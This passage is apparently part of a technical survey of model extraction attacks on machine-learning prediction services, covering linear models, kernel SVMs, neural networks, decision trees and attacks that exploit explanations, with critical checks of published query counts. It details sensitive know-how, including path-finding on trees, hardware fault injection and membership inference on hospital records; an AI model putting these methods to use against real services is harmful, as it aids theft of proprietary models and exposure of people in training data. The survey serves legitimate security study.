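1. Find the largest ellipsoid in which every set of weights agrees with all the answers so far.
2. Consider only queries at right angles to the centre of the ellipsoid. Half of the weights in the ellipsoid predict a positive label for such a query and half predict a negative one, so either answer rules out half of them.
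3. Among these queries, send the one that points in the direction in which the ellipsoid is longest.

In symbols, step 1 is

maximise log det S, subject to yᵢ(μ·xᵢ) ≥ ‖S xᵢ‖ for every past query xᵢ, and ‖μ‖ ≤ 1

where μ is the centre of the ellipsoid, S is a matrix that describes its size and shape, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the target's label. The quantity log det S grows with the ellipsoid's volume. Each constraint requires all the weights in the ellipsoid to give xᵢ the label that the target gave. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local optimum.

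Without step 3, the ellipsoid could become long and thin. Its volume would be close to zero, but the copier would still be very uncertain about the weights in one direction. Cutting across the longest direction shrinks the ellipsoid's length as well as its volume. To send several queries at once, the copier can cut across several of the longest directions.

This method also works for a model with a constant term if the copier treats the constant as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. The copier then rescales each query so that this feature equals 1, and reverses the label if the scaling factor is negative. This works only if the service accepts the rescaled values.

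Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the method on random targets with 25, 50 and 75 features. After m queries on a target with d features, the error was about e^(−m/2d). With 25 features, it halved about every 35 queries and would reach 0.0001 after about 460. They report that this is under 3% of the queries required by *uncertainty sampling*, which here constructs random queries on the boundary of the current estimate. Uncertainty sampling would therefore need more than 15,000 queries, but the experiments stopped at 1,000, so the comparison seems to rely on extrapolation.

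The error rate was also measured in experiments, not proven. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen et al., 2017) later proved that a different method needs at most a constant factor more queries than the best possible method. This different method splits a problem with d features into d − 1 smaller problems and combines the results.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' method against linear models trained on real data. For a digit classifier with 64 features, the method reached an error of 0.0001 in 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's price. Lowd and Meek's method used 1,879 queries on the same data and ended with an error of 0.665, which corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees between the true boundary and the extracted one.

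That comparison probably makes Lowd and Meek's method look worse than it is. The method can find every weight to within any chosen percentage, and 1% errors in the weights could not produce a 39-degree error. The line searches may have been too coarse, or the copier may have treated too many small weights as zero. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the method is not designed to minimise this kind of error.

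### Retraining a substitute

The methods so far calculate the weights of a linear model with two classes. Tramèr and colleagues also tried a more general approach, which is to train a substitute on labelled queries and hope that a model that fits them will have nearly the same boundary as the target. They compared three ways to choose the queries:

- Uniform retraining draws all the inputs at random from the input space.
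- Line-search retraining looks for points close to the target's boundary, then trains the substitute on all the labelled inputs.
- Adaptive retraining divides the budget into rounds. It starts with random inputs, and in each later round it queries points on the current substitute's boundary, where the substitute is least certain, before retraining.

Adaptive retraining uses the substitute to construct queries, as Papernot and colleagues' seed expansion does, but it needs no seed set.

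The table compares the average number of queries Tramèr and colleagues used with and without confidence scores. The figures with scores come from equation solving, which gave perfect or nearly perfect copies. The label-only figures come from adaptive retraining, except for the neural networks, where the choice of strategy made little difference.

| Target | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Agreement with labels only |
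|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
| Softmax regression | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network, 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.16% |
| SVM with a radial kernel | no scores available | 2,050 | over 99% |

For two-class linear models, Lowd and Meek's method needed 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most. Adaptive retraining did better when queries were few, but Lowd and Meek's method was the most efficient once there were enough queries for a line search along every feature. It averaged 50 queries per parameter, compared with about ten in the worked example, presumably because the searches were more precise and sometimes had to go a long way to reach the boundary. At Google's 2016 price, hiding the scores would have raised the average cost of a copy from about two cents to a dollar.

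Adaptive retraining also works when the service transforms the inputs. Many services use *one-hot encoding*, which turns a feature such as occupation into a set of yes-or-no features, exactly one of which is on. A copier who can choose only the occupation cannot move these features gradually, so line searches fail. Tramèr and colleagues found that this restriction made no major difference to the accuracy of adaptive retraining.

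Lowd and Meek's method does not apply to models with more than two classes, even if every piece of the boundary is flat. A ten-class model can have a separate boundary for each of 45 pairs of classes, and a label change along a line gives information about only one. On softmax models, adaptive retraining worked best, and line-search retraining did no better than random queries. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the line searches had to divide the query budget among too many boundaries.

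Copying a softmax model from labels alone took 100 times as many queries as copying it from scores, up to 65,000 for the digit classifier. The copies agreed with their targets more often on real test inputs than on random ones. Real inputs tended to lie far from the boundaries, so small errors in the boundaries rarely changed their labels.

### Polynomial kernels

An SVM can use a kernel to get a curved boundary. It then computes a weighted sum of the input's similarities to stored training examples, as in kernel logistic regression, and adds a constant. With a *polynomial kernel*, K(x, x′) = (x·x′ + 1)^p, the boundary is curved in the original features but flat in a larger set of features made from their products and powers.

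With one feature and p = 2, multiplying out the kernel gives

(xx′ + 1)² = x²x′² + 2xx′ + 1

This is the same as multiplying the lists (x², √2·x, 1) and (x′², √2·x′, 1) entry by entry and adding the results, so the model is linear in x and x². With two features, the new list contains x1², x2², x1x2, x1 and x2. The circular boundary x1² + x2² = 1 becomes the straight line z1 + z2 = 1, where z1 = x1² and z2 = x2². Tramèr and colleagues therefore proposed applying Lowd and Meek's method to the new features.

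But Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that some combinations of the new features do not correspond to any input. If x is 0.5, then x² must be 0.25, so the copier cannot keep x fixed and search along x². Lowd and Meek's method of changing one feature at a time can therefore require impossible queries when applied to the new features.

A copier could get around this by running line searches on real inputs and then solving for the weights. Every boundary point gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and the constant. With two features and p = 2, there are six unknowns, but their overall scale doesn't matter, so five suitable points are enough. With 100 features and p = 2, the copier needs 5,150 boundary points, each with its own line search.

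### Radial kernels

This approach fails for the radial-basis-function kernel, e^(−γ‖x − x′‖²). With one feature, the kernel is e^(−γx²)·e^(−γx′²)·e^(2γxx′), and the last factor is an infinite sum:

e^(2γxx′) = 1 + 2γxx′ + (2γxx′)²/2 + (2γxx′)³/6 + …

Each power of x needs its own feature, so the list of features is infinite, and no finite number of boundary points determines all the weights. Tramèr and colleagues tried approximating the list with a finite one, but adaptive retraining worked better.

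Adaptive retraining needs a value for γ, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The copier can train substitutes with several values on the same answers from the target and keep the one that best matches those answers, so this takes no extra queries. Kernel SVMs were harder to copy than linear models, but the largest budgets, which averaged 2,050 queries, still gave over 99% agreement.

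Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a variant called *extended adaptive training*. In each round, the copier generates a batch of random inputs, computes the substitute's total for each, and sends the target only the input whose total is closest to zero. The copier then retrains the substitute on the answer. Retraining after every query keeps the copier from using an out-of-date substitute to choose a whole round of queries.

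| Data | Adaptive retraining, queries | Agreement (%) | Extended version, queries | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 11,301 | 98.5 | 1,001 | 94.5 |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3 | 119 | 96.4 |
| Census income | 10,901 | 96.98 | 48 | 98.2 |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5 | 166 | 94.8 |

They report that the extended version cut queries by a factor of 5 to 224, but these figures probably overstate the improvement. On three of the four data sets, its copy disagreed with the target at least three times as often as the copy from adaptive retraining.

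The older method also seems to have used a fixed number of queries, even if fewer would have been enough. The mushroom records have 112 features in Tramèr and colleagues' version of the data, and the method's count of 11,301 equals 100 queries for each of 113 parameters, plus one. The other three counts fit the same formula. A fair test would stop both methods at the same level of agreement.

The census result is the most impressive, because agreement rose with only 48 queries. But Tramèr and colleagues' version has 108 features, more than twice the number of queries, so the target may have been unusually easy to copy, for instance because it gave most inputs the same label.

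### Neural networks

Adaptive queries helped much less with neural networks. Neither line-search nor adaptive retraining did much better than random queries at the budgets Tramèr and colleagues tested. With 100 queries per parameter, the copies agreed with their targets on 99.16% of test inputs and 98.24% of uniformly random ones. The networks had only 20 hidden neurons, but copying them from labels still took 20 times as many queries as solving equations with scores, and the copies agreed less with their targets.

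One likely reason is that a network's boundary can bend in many places. A point near a linear model's boundary gives information about the whole boundary, but a point near a network's boundary may give little information about the rest of it. An early substitute can also have its boundary in the wrong place, and queries along it are then no more useful than random ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues add that it is very hard to work out which networks an answer rules out, so the halving approach doesn't carry over easily. The label-only attacks that recover a ReLU network's weights avoid this problem by following the target's own boundary to its bends.

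## Tracing the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree's output is constant between its jumps, whereas a ReLU network's is linear between its bends, so a tree's answers give a copier much less information. For example, a tree might refuse applicants with an income of up to 0.5, with a confidence of 0.8, and approve the rest with a confidence of 0.9. Incomes of 0.2 and 0.49 both return "refuse, 0.8". The confidence is calculated from the training examples that ended up at the leaf, not from the threshold, so the copier can't solve for the threshold however many of these answers it collects. Gradients don't help either, and expanding a seed set along a substitute's gradient gave poor copies of trees.

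An answer can still show which leaf the input reached, if the copier can tell the leaves apart. Tramèr and colleagues' *path-finding* attack relies on this.

### Exploring one leaf at a time

Path-finding uses the prediction and its confidence score together as an identifier for the leaf. BigML reported confidence to five decimal places, so two leaves that both predict "refuse" would often have different identifiers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list Google and Microsoft as returning the exact leaf that an input reached. The method needs a single tree, since a forest returns only the combined answer of many trees.

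The copier keeps a queue of inputs, which at first holds one random input, and repeats four steps:

1. Take an input from the queue, send it to the target and note the identifier. If the copier has already explored that leaf, move on to the next input.
2. For each continuous feature, such as income, keep the other features fixed and use line search to find every value at which the identifier changes.
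3. For each categorical feature, such as colour, try every category.
4. Record which values keep the input in the current leaf, and add to the queue one input for each other leaf that turned up.

When the queue is empty, the copier has a list of leaves, each with its output and the conditions for reaching it. This list is enough to reproduce the target's output on any input.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that tests two features, Size and Color. Size runs from 0 to 100, and the first input is red with Size 50. The copier keeps the color red, sets Size to 0 and then to 100, and gets two new identifiers, so there must be a threshold on each side of 50.

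If sizes are whole numbers, the copier can find the lower threshold by trying 25, 37, 43, 40 and 41. Sizes 25, 37 and 40 return the same identifier as Size 0, while 43 and 41 return the same identifier as Size 50, so the answer changes just above 40. Six more queries (75, 62, 56, 59, 60 and 61) place the upper threshold just above 60. The copier then returns to Size 50 and tries the four other colors. Blue and green each lead to a new leaf, while yellow and orange share one.

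Exploring this leaf takes 18 queries: one for the first input, two for the ends of the range, 11 for the thresholds and four for the colors. The copier now knows that red items with a size above 40 and up to 60 reach this leaf, and the queue holds inputs for five other leaves.

Finding one threshold takes at most about log₂(b/ε) queries, where b is the length of the feature's range and ε is the precision. For a range of 100, this is 7 queries at a precision of 1 and 17 at a precision of 0.001.

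### Why the search finds every leaf

Tramèr and colleagues proved that path-finding visits every leaf if all the identifiers are different and no feature has thresholds closer together than ε. Suppose the copier has explored one leaf but missed another. The paths from the root to these leaves separate at some node, which might test Size. While exploring the first leaf, the copier varied Size over its whole range, so it must have found a leaf on the other side of that node. This new leaf shares more of its path with the missing leaf than the first one does. Exploring it leads to a leaf that shares still more, and this continues until the copier reaches the missing leaf.

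The number of queries grows at most in proportion to

m·(d_cat·k + d_cont·m·log₂(b/ε))

where m is the number of leaves, d_cat is the number of categorical features with k categories each, and d_cont is the number of continuous features. The copier explores each leaf once and tests every feature there. A categorical feature takes k queries. A continuous feature could have up to m thresholds, each with its own line search, which is why m appears twice.

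This worst case is very pessimistic. The largest tree that Tramèr and colleagues copied had 318 leaves and 31 features. If all the features were continuous and each threshold took ten queries to find, the formula would give about 31 million queries. Copying the tree actually took 101,057, presumably because most features have only a few thresholds along any one line.

### Leaving features blank

Path-finding repeats a lot of work. If the root tests whether Size is above 40, the copier may find that threshold again while exploring many leaves. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this with a *top-down* version, which works on services that accept incomplete inputs. In BigML's trees, every internal node has its own prediction and confidence score. If a node tests a feature the customer left blank, the tree stops there and returns that node's prediction and score.

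The copier starts with a blank input, which stops at the root, and then fills in one feature at a time. Only the feature that the root tests moves the input to another node. The copier finds the root's threshold or categories as before, then repeats the process on each node below it.

BigML's answers made this even easier because they listed every feature that was in the input or on its path through the tree. If the copier sent only a size and the answer listed Size and Color, the input had stopped at a node that tests Color. The copier did not have to try the other features to find which one the node tests.

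### Eight trees from BigML

Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions on eight trees from BigML's public gallery, which the service's users had trained for their own purposes. They downloaded the trees and queried them locally, using only the information that BigML's online service would have returned. Six of the trees predict classes, and the other two are *regression trees*, which predict a number, here medical charges or the price of Bitcoin.

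In the table, agreement is the percentage of held-out real inputs on which the copy matched the target.

| Tree | Leaves | Different identifiers | Queries, complete inputs | Agreement | Queries, top-down | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state, from tax records | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100.00 | 29,609 | 100.00 |
| Steak preference | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45 | 4,013 | 100.00 |
| Happiness | 159 | 113 | 7,434 | 99.98 | 2,752 | 100.00 |
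| Importance of an email | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 99.13 | 4,081 | 99.81 |
| Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20 | 21,808 | 99.70 |
| German Credit (loan risk) | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100.00 | 1,150 | 100.00 |
| Medical charges | 49 | 49 | 5,966 | 100.00 | 1,788 | 100.00 |
| Bitcoin price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100.00 | 7,390 | 100.00 |

Leaving features blank cut the number of queries by a factor of 1.5 to 4.3 on every tree except the steak one. On that tree, the version with complete inputs used fewer queries only because it stopped after visiting a fraction of the leaves.

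The copies were perfect whenever every leaf had its own identifier. This is much more likely in a regression tree, where the prediction itself can be different at every leaf.

The copier can miss a split when two leaves have the same identifier. Suppose blue items at Size 50 get the same answer as red ones. The copier sees no change when it switches from red to blue, so it records that both colors lead to the same leaf. This does no harm if the blue branch is a single leaf with the same output. But if the tree also tests the weight of blue items, the copier has seen the answer for only one weight. It may never queue another blue input, and then the copy will be wrong for blue items of other weights.

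Tramèr and colleagues added a partial fix. If an input returns an identifier the copier has already seen but doesn't meet the conditions recorded for that leaf, it must have reached a different leaf, which the copier then explores. This helps only if such an input enters the queue.

The top-down version copied even the steak tree perfectly, which surprised Tramèr and colleagues because the tree's 193 leaves share only 28 identifiers. It probably succeeded because the list of features in BigML's answers shows that a node tests Color even if every color leads to the same answer.

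On the spam tree, the copy made from complete inputs matched the target on 100.00% of uniformly random inputs but only 87.20% of real emails. The missed splits must affect a tiny part of the input space that contains many real emails.

The researchers also ran a test on the live service, using a German Credit tree that they had trained in one account and copied from another. They got the number, type and range of the features from BigML's gallery. Both versions of the attack recovered the tree's paths exactly, using the same numbers of queries as in the table. The two versions took about 17 and 11 minutes, mostly spent waiting for answers, because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. At BigML's minimum charge, the 1,150 top-down queries would have cost between about $0.12 and $5.75, depending on the customer's subscription, though a model's owner could charge more.

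### Trees as sums of parities

Path-finding depends heavily on the confidence scores. Without them, a two-class tree has only two identifiers, and most leaves are indistinguishable. Tramèr and colleagues did not test label-only attacks on trees, and they did not expect retraining a substitute to work well. The usual training algorithms are greedy: they pick the best split for the root and fix it before moving to the nodes below. A slightly different set of examples can therefore produce a different root and a different tree.

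One label-only method had existed since 1993, when Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour published *Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum*. It applies to trees with yes-or-no features and two classes, written as +1 and −1. Any such tree is a weighted sum of simple functions called *parities*, just as a sound wave is a sum of pure tones. Each parity depends on a particular set of features and equals +1 if an even number of them are "yes" and −1 if an odd number are.

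For example, suppose a tree returns −1 only if features x1 and x2 are both "yes". It then equals

f = ½ + ½χ₁ + ½χ₂ − ½χ₁₂

where χ₁ is the parity of x1 alone, χ₂ the parity of x2 alone and χ₁₂ the parity of both. If both features are "yes", χ₁ and χ₂ are −1 and χ₁₂ is +1, so the sum is ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1. The other three combinations give +1.

The weight of a parity is the average of f times that parity over all inputs, so the copier can estimate it from random queries. But with 30 features, there are about a billion parities, far too many to check individually.

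A small tree has few large weights. A leaf reached after k tests contributes to 2^k parities, with a weight of at most 1/2^k in each, so the sizes of all the tree's weights add up to no more than its number of leaves. In the example, the same four parities would have all the weight even if the input had 28 more features that the tree never tested. The copier can ignore the small weights with little loss of accuracy.

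To find the parities with large weights, the copier divides the parities into those that include x1 and those that don't, and estimates the sum of the squared weights in each group. A group with a very small sum cannot contain a large weight, so the copier discards it. The copier then divides the remaining groups according to x2, and so on. Since all the squared weights add up to 1, only a limited number of groups can remain after each round. Finally, the copier multiplies each remaining parity by its weight, adds up the results, and predicts +1 if the total is positive and −1 if negative.

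To estimate a group's sum, the copier needs pairs of inputs that match on every feature not yet used to divide the groups and vary at random on the others. Collected data would rarely contain such pairs, so the copier has to construct them.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a result in which, with probability 1 − δ, the copy disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ε of random inputs. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, the number of nodes, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Tramèr and colleagues cite a less favourable bound, polynomial in the number of features and in 2 to the power of the tree's depth. The two are compatible because the first allows a small error and the second is for an exact copy. In a very lopsided tree, whose depth is close to its number of leaves, the second bound grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Path-finding on a tree with yes-or-no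 features needs only about as many queries as the number of leaves times the number of features, so the unique identifiers make an exponential difference in such cases.

The method extends to features with several categories and to regression trees. Continuous features would first have to be divided into ranges. The method outputs a list of weighted parities instead of a tree, and its guarantee is for uniformly random inputs, so it may not hold for realistic ones. Neither Tramèr and colleagues nor Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the method.

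### Querying the doubtful inputs

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested one label-only method, *importance-weighted active learning*, which Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues had developed for other purposes. The copier generates random inputs one at a time and decides whether each is worth a query.

For each input, the copier compares the tree that best fits the answers so far with a variant that gives this input a different label. If the variant fits almost as well, the label is in doubt, and the copier sends the query. If the variant fits much worse, the copier sends the query only with a small probability, p. The copier measures the error of a tree after n inputs as

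error = (1/n) × the sum of 1/p over all queried inputs that the tree gets wrong

with p = 1 for inputs that were certain to be queried. An input with a one-in-ten chance of selection thus counts ten times if the copier queries it, to make up for similar inputs that the copier skipped. Without this weighting, doubtful inputs would have too much influence on the choice of tree.

The rule for "almost as well" is strict. The copier always sends the query if the difference in error is at most

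√(c·log n / (n − 1)) + c·log n / (n − 1)

With c = 8, the value used in Beygelzimer and colleagues' tree experiments, this limit is about 0.29 after 1,000 inputs and 0.03 after 100,000. If the variant changes the label of only one leaf, the difference can't be much larger than the share of inputs that reach that leaf. Even after 100,000 inputs, the copier would therefore query nearly every input that reaches a leaf receiving less than 3% of all inputs, and a tree with a hundred leaves has many such leaves.

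The results are consistent with this. The table compares the method with path-finding and gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Data | Path-finding, queries | Label-only, queries | Target's accuracy | Label-only copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2 | 80.2 |
| Steak preference | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1 | 73.1 |
| Iris flowers | 246 | 361 | 86.8 | 89.4 |
| Happiness | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0 | 79.3 |

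On the census and happiness data, working from labels alone took about 13 times as many queries. At Google's 2016 minimum price, the census tree would have cost $122 instead of $9. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the increase nominal and stress that their method needs no confidence scores, leaf identifiers or blank features.

However, similar accuracy does not mean the copies were faithful. The census tree and its copy could disagree on up to 38.6% of the test inputs if they made their mistakes on different people. The steak copy must have disagreed with its target on at least 21% of its test inputs, because its accuracy was 21 points higher. It is hard to see how a copy trained only on the target's answers could be so much more accurate than the target.

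The experiments also divided continuous features into ranges beforehand, so they don't show how well the method finds exact thresholds, which is the main task in path-finding.

### Adding information from the hardware

Two recent attacks combine queries with information that leaks from the machine running the tree. In *BarkBeetle*, Wang, Sander and colleagues (2025) argue that query-only attacks need too many queries or depend on information that a service can easily withhold. They also point out that path-finding misses repeated tests of the same feature. If a path requires x to be below 9, then below 6, and then above 3, path-finding recovers only the range between 3 and 6. The omission doesn't affect the copy's predictions, but Wang and colleagues say repeated tests show how important a feature is and give clues about the training data.

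Their attack uses *fault injection*, a physical disturbance that makes a device compute something incorrectly. The attacker can force the result of the comparison at a chosen node, sending an input down a branch it would not normally take, and see whether the answer changes. This separates the effects of several tests on the same feature.

Wang and colleagues simulated the attack on five trees and ran path-finding on the same trees, without blank features.

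| Tree | Leaves | Path-finding, queries | With faults, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 9 | 169 | 164 |
| Diabetes | 11 | 256 | 248 |
| Medical charges | 50 | 2,541 | 1,718 |
| Bitcoin price | 147 | 11,460 | 4,092 |
| Energy use of appliances | 158 | 10,342 | 5,355 |

Hardware faults made almost no difference to the number of queries needed on the small trees and reduced it by at most a factor of 2.8 on the larger ones. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, leaving features blank gave a larger reduction on the medical and Bitcoin trees and required no access to the hardware. The trees were not identical, so the comparison is rough. Wang and colleagues excluded queries with blank features because few services accept them, and those that do can stop doing so.

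The simulation also assumed that every fault worked the first time. In a test on a real circuit board with the diabetes tree, inducing the 29 faults took many failed attempts. The paper reports about 1,900 extra runs in its introduction but 703 in its results. Even the lower figure brings the total to about 950 runs, nearly four times as many as path-finding needed.

*TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) makes similar criticisms of query-only attacks. It adds that in realistic conditions, where attackers get no detailed answers, these attacks often produce poor copies or none at all. Its attacker receives only the prediction and cannot leave features blank, but controls the server that runs the tree. The tree runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area meant to hide programs and data even from the server's operator. Sander and colleagues found that an operator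 could still observe whether each test sent an input left or right.

With this record, the attacker can distinguish even leaves that give the same answer. To find out which feature a node tests, the attacker changes one feature at a time until the input takes the other branch at that node. A single line search then finds the threshold. Every query also gives information about all the other nodes on its path, which narrows later searches.

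The published formulas give an idea of the difference. For a tree with m leaves, depth h and d continuous features, the number of queries grows in proportion to these quantities:

| Attack | Growth in queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Path-finding | m²·d·log₂(b/ε) | 1,638,400 |
| BarkBeetle | m·d·(2h + log₂(b/ε)) | 33,280 |
| TrEEStealer | m·d + m·log₂(b/ε) | 2,560 |

The example has 128 leaves, a depth of 8, ten features and ten queries per threshold. The formulas describe worst cases and omit constants, and the measured savings from faults were far smaller than they suggest. Path-finding may search for the same threshold from many leaves, but an attacker who can see the branches needs to search for it only once, which explains Sander and colleagues' formula.

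Both hardware attacks require much more access than a prediction service gives its customers. They are a greater concern for a company that sells devices containing its model, or that rents servers from someone it does not trust.

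## Choosing queries from the explanations a service returns

Many services explain their predictions because customers want to know why a model refused a loan or flagged a scan. An attacker copying the model can learn more from these explanations than from labels alone. A gradient shows how the score responds to each feature, a list of important features shows which ones are worth changing, and a counterfactual explanation provides a point on the other side of the decision boundary.

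### Gradients

A common explanation for image classifiers is the *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that most affected a prediction. The simplest kind is the gradient of the model's score with respect to the pixels. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues argued that a service offering such maps would effectively reveal its model.

In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one query reveals them all. In logistic regression, the gradient is the weights multiplied by f(x)(1 − f(x)), where f(x) is the score. The target in the earlier equation-solving example had weights (2, −1) and a constant of 0.5. At (0, 0), it returns a score of 0.622 and a gradient of (0.470, −0.235). Dividing the gradient by 0.622 × 0.378 gives the weights, and the logit of the score gives the constant. This takes one query, whereas solving from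 scores alone took three.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Milli and colleagues find the kinks by line search and get each neuron's weights from the jump in the gradient, as in the attacks of Carlini and colleagues. Here the service returns each gradient, so the copier doesn't have to measure it one feature at a time. After finding every neuron, the copier uses a few more outputs to work out the signs of the weights.

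With h hidden neurons, the method takes on the order of h·log h queries, however many features the input has, which is close to the minimum. A network with 784 inputs and 32 hidden neurons has 25,120 parameters, and a query that returns an output and a gradient supplies 785 numbers, so at least 32 queries are necessary. If queries return only outputs, at least 25,120 are necessary. That bound is for numerical outputs, and bare labels would presumably require more queries, although *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, presents the comparison as one with label queries. The method's proof assumes that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others', which rules out a hidden layer wider than the input.

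For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a substitute to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs. A convolutional network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. On CIFAR-10, gradients cut the queries by a factor of 100 for a similar network, but only by about 10 for two larger ones. Gradients reduce the number of queries partly because each reply contains more data, since even one gradient for a digit has 784 numbers.

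Gradients also made random noise more useful for queries. Trained on 10 noise images with their gradients, the substitute digit model reached 84% accuracy, compared with 71% when trained on 10,000 noise images without gradients. Even for a noise image, the gradient shows which pixels affect the target network's output.

### Lists of important features

The gradient service in those experiments was hypothetical. In *AUTOLYCUS*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) used two explanation tools that they say the main cloud platforms offer. *LIME* makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the outputs. It reports the most influential features with a range for each, such as humidity above some limit. *SHAP* uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features, but gives no ranges.

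AUTOLYCUS starts with a few seeds and keeps a queue of inputs to try:

1. Send the next input and record its label and explanation.
2. Pick the k most important features, usually three.
3. With LIME, move each of these features just past the limit in the explanation. With SHAP, which gives no limit, move it up or down by a fixed step.
4. Add the new inputs to the queue, and stop expanding a class once it has enough examples.

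In one example, a model that recommends crops classifies an input with a humidity of 91.71 as suitable for oranges. LIME lists humidity among the top features, so the copier's next query changes only the humidity, to 88.49. The feature limits that LIME gives describe its own linear model and may not match the target's boundary, but they can help the copier decide where to search for it. Finally, the copier trains a substitute on all the labelled inputs.

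Oksuz and colleagues tested the attack on decision trees, random forests, logistic regression, nearest-neighbour classifiers, naive Bayes and small neural networks. They gave the copier one seed per class with LIME and five with SHAP. The table compares some of their results with the query counts they cite for earlier methods, which had copied these targets perfectly.

| Target | Tool | Queries | Agreement (%) | Earlier method | Queries |
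|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, logistic | LIME | 100 | 100 | Equation solving | 644 |
| Iris flowers, tree | LIME | 10 | 100 | Path-finding | 246 |
| Census, logistic | SHAP | 1,000 | 99.8 | Equation solving | 1,485 |
| Census, tree | SHAP | 1,000 | 93.7 | Path-finding | 18,323 |

The comparison with equation solving is misleading because Tramèr and colleagues used many of their 644 and 1,485 queries to find how Amazon had divided each feature into ranges. Without that step, equation solving takes 15 queries to copy a model with four flower measurements and three classes, though it needs confidence scores, which AUTOLYCUS does not use. The perfect results on the flower data are also weak evidence, because the test set had only about 22 flowers.

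The census tree is a better test. AUTOLYCUS used about an eighteenth of path-finding's queries, but its copy gave the wrong answer on 6.3% of the test inputs. AUTOLYCUS can miss branches that neither the seeds nor the explanations lead to. Query counts also don't include all the work, since LIME runs the target on many altered inputs to produce each explanation, and the copier gets a summary of those answers from a single query.

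The choice of k matters when many features affect the prediction. Agreement with a logistic model of the census data never rose above 77% when the copier explored one feature per input, but reached 95% with five. Oksuz and colleagues consider this form of the attack useless against image classifiers, because changing one pixel at a time reveals almost nothing.

### The same search without explanations

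In *LoMime*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) adapt their earlier method, AUTOLYCUS, to services that return only labels. The new method still alters known inputs but chooses the features to alter at random. The copier makes several altered versions of each seed and uses the current substitute to pick the most useful ones. The selection favours inputs that the substitute classifies with low confidence, that differ from one another, and that lie near the substitute's past errors.

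The purpose is *membership inference*, finding out whether a particular record was in the target's training data. An earlier label-only attack needed about 10,000 queries for each record. LoMime instead uses its queries to build a substitute, then tests any number of records on it without querying the target again. The table shows the results at the largest budgets.

| Data | Queries | Agreement (%) | Membership accuracy on substitute (%) | On target (%) |
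|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 100,000 | 91.3 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| Purchases | 1 million | 96.2 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| Texas hospital records | 1 million | 88.6 | 76.6 | 81.0 |

With a million queries, the earlier attack would cover only 100 records. But smaller budgets gave much poorer results. With 100,000 queries, the substitute model for the purchases data agreed with its target on 72.7% of inputs, and membership accuracy was 68.0%. For the hospital records, the gap from the target is 4.4 percentage points, not the roughly one point that Oksuz and colleagues claim.

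LoMime needs some initial data, but not a large public dataset. The copier began with 150 records for the locations dataset and 1,000 for each of the others, about a tenth the size of the target's training set. The targets were deliberately overfitted, which makes training-set membership easier to detect. These datasets have between 446 and 6,170 features, far more than most datasets in the AUTOLYCUS tests, so the larger budgets don't show how many queries an explanation saves.

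### Counterfactuals as training examples

A counterfactual explanation gives the copier a second labelled input with every query, and the copier can train on both. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs tested this in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) on three small neural networks, one each for predicting reoffending, credit card default, and income from census records.

After 1,000 queries, the substitutes agreed with their targets on about 94%, 93% and 98% of test inputs. Knowing the target's architecture made little difference, but asking for several varied counterfactuals per query improved the substitutes. The copier could send all the queries in one batch.

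For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained substitutes on labels alone. The census substitute agreed with its target on only 81.28% of inputs after 8,059 queries. This baseline seems unusually weak. Its accuracy was 76.06%, and about 76% of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted this for everyone would be about as accurate. Counterfactuals prevent this failure because every query adds one example of each class, but a copier could also balance the classes in other ways.

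The choice of starting inputs still mattered. Agreement on the census data stayed at about 93% when the copier had no real records and knew only how common each value of each feature was. It fell to about 85%, only a few points above the weak baseline, when the copier drew every feature uniformly at random. A counterfactual is as close as possible to its query, so an unrealistic query probably leads to an unrealistic part of the boundary.

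### Why the copied boundary shifts

Treating a counterfactual as an ordinary training example can put the substitute's boundary in the wrong place. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income exceeds 0.5. The copier asks about an income of 0.1, which the bank refuses, returning 0.51 as a counterfactual. Training tends to place a boundary well away from the examples on both sides, so the substitute may put it near 0.3 and approve an applicant at 0.4 whom the bank would refuse.

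*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) corrects this with a second query. The copier sends the counterfactual, 0.51, back to the service and gets a counterfactual of that, perhaps 0.49, then trains on this pair and discards the original query. The two points are about equally far from the boundary on opposite sides, so their midpoint is close to the boundary.

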